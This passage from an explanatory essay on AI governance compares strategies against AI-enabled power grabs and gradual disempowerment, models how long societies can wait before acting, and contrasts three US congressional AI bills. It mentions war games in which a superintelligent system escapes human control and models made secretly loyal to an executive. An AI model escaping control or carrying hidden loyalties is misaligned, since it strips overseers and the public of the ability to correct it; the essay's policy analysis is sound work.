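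The figures are invented, and the model treats each group of leaders as independent. Kokotajlo worries that a dozen chief executives and three presidents might agree to share power. Adding developers would then increase the chance of an accident without doing much to prevent a seizure of power. Plan A therefore also lets the public see how companies train their models, which would make it harder to make a model secretly loyal to an executive or a president.

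Wider access also means different things in different proposals. Letting everyone use a model through a company's service spreads its benefits and still lets the company block dangerous requests. Publishing the weights spreads control as well, but it can't be undone.

### Waiting until the problems appear

Davidson's case for waiting is that gradual problems leave time to respond, and that people will later know more about them and have better AI to help. But Douglas and Cotton-Barratt's work on disempowerment spirals suggests that the problem may meanwhile weaken the people who are supposed to solve it.

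Which of them is right depends on how fast the problem grows relative to society's capacity to solve it. Suppose a problem would take a tenth of that capacity to solve today, and the effort needed grows by 10 per cent a year. If capacity stays the same, people can wait about 24 years before the problem becomes too large to solve. If capacity shrinks by 5 per cent a year, they have less than 16 years. If it grows by 5 per cent a year, they have nearly 50, and if it grows faster than the effort needed, the problem remains solvable however long they wait.

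So officials who plan to wait should track both the damage and their own ability to respond. They could check whether regulators can still understand the companies they oversee without using those companies' AI, and whether governments still carry out policies that AI companies oppose. If AI improves public decision-making as much as Davidson hopes, these checks should show it.

The AI Futures Project's war games show how waiting can fail in a fast scenario. The team had run about 100 by July 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China agreed to shut down their AI in quite a few of these games, but usually after a superintelligent system had already escaped human control. Astral Codex Ten says that governments can't react well unless they know what they are aiming for. Kokotajlo expects people to muddle through whatever they plan, but thinks they will do it better if they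 have considered the options in advance.

Davidson's criticism of Plan A suggests timing each intervention by how hard it would be to introduce later. He would limit computing power first because governments could easily allow more data centres later, but would find it very hard to destroy ones that people depended on. The same reasoning supports measuring human influence now, since nobody can go back later to record how much people had. Limits on AI ownership would also be easier to pass before automated companies own much and can lobby to keep it. An expensive programme to subsidise human work could wait for clearer evidence of what was going wrong, because governments could start it later without taking anything away from anyone.

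### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in where else they would intervene.

| Proposal | Distinctive measure | Failure it mainly addresses |
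|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Officials who don't know how dangerous a model is |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Companies that release unsafe models too early |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm and possible limits on the pace of progress | Hidden dangers inside a company, and the pressure to race |

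The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. That version required independent audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. Audits and incident reports fit decision-centred stories best, because they help only if someone acts on what they reveal.

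Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act might have prevented the hospital deaths in Veld's scenario, because making every company wait for approval would have reduced the pressure to launch first. But OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, so a check just before public release would not have covered it.

The SAFE AI Act draft proposes putting government evaluators inside AI developers. At OpenBrain, they could have seen the warning signs without waiting for a leak. The draft would also make developers pay for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. That gives every company a reason to be careful, much as Critch recommends, but only about harms that a court can trace to a particular model. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to Plan A. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and in *AI 2027*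 humanity's last plausible chance to keep control comes only ten months after the theft of Agent-2.

The main provisions of all three proposals do little to address gradual disempowerment. They would not make employers or governments more dependent on people, or track whether that dependence was shrinking. They also would not bind companies in China, so an American official deciding whether to block a model would still have to consider how far behind Chinese companies were.
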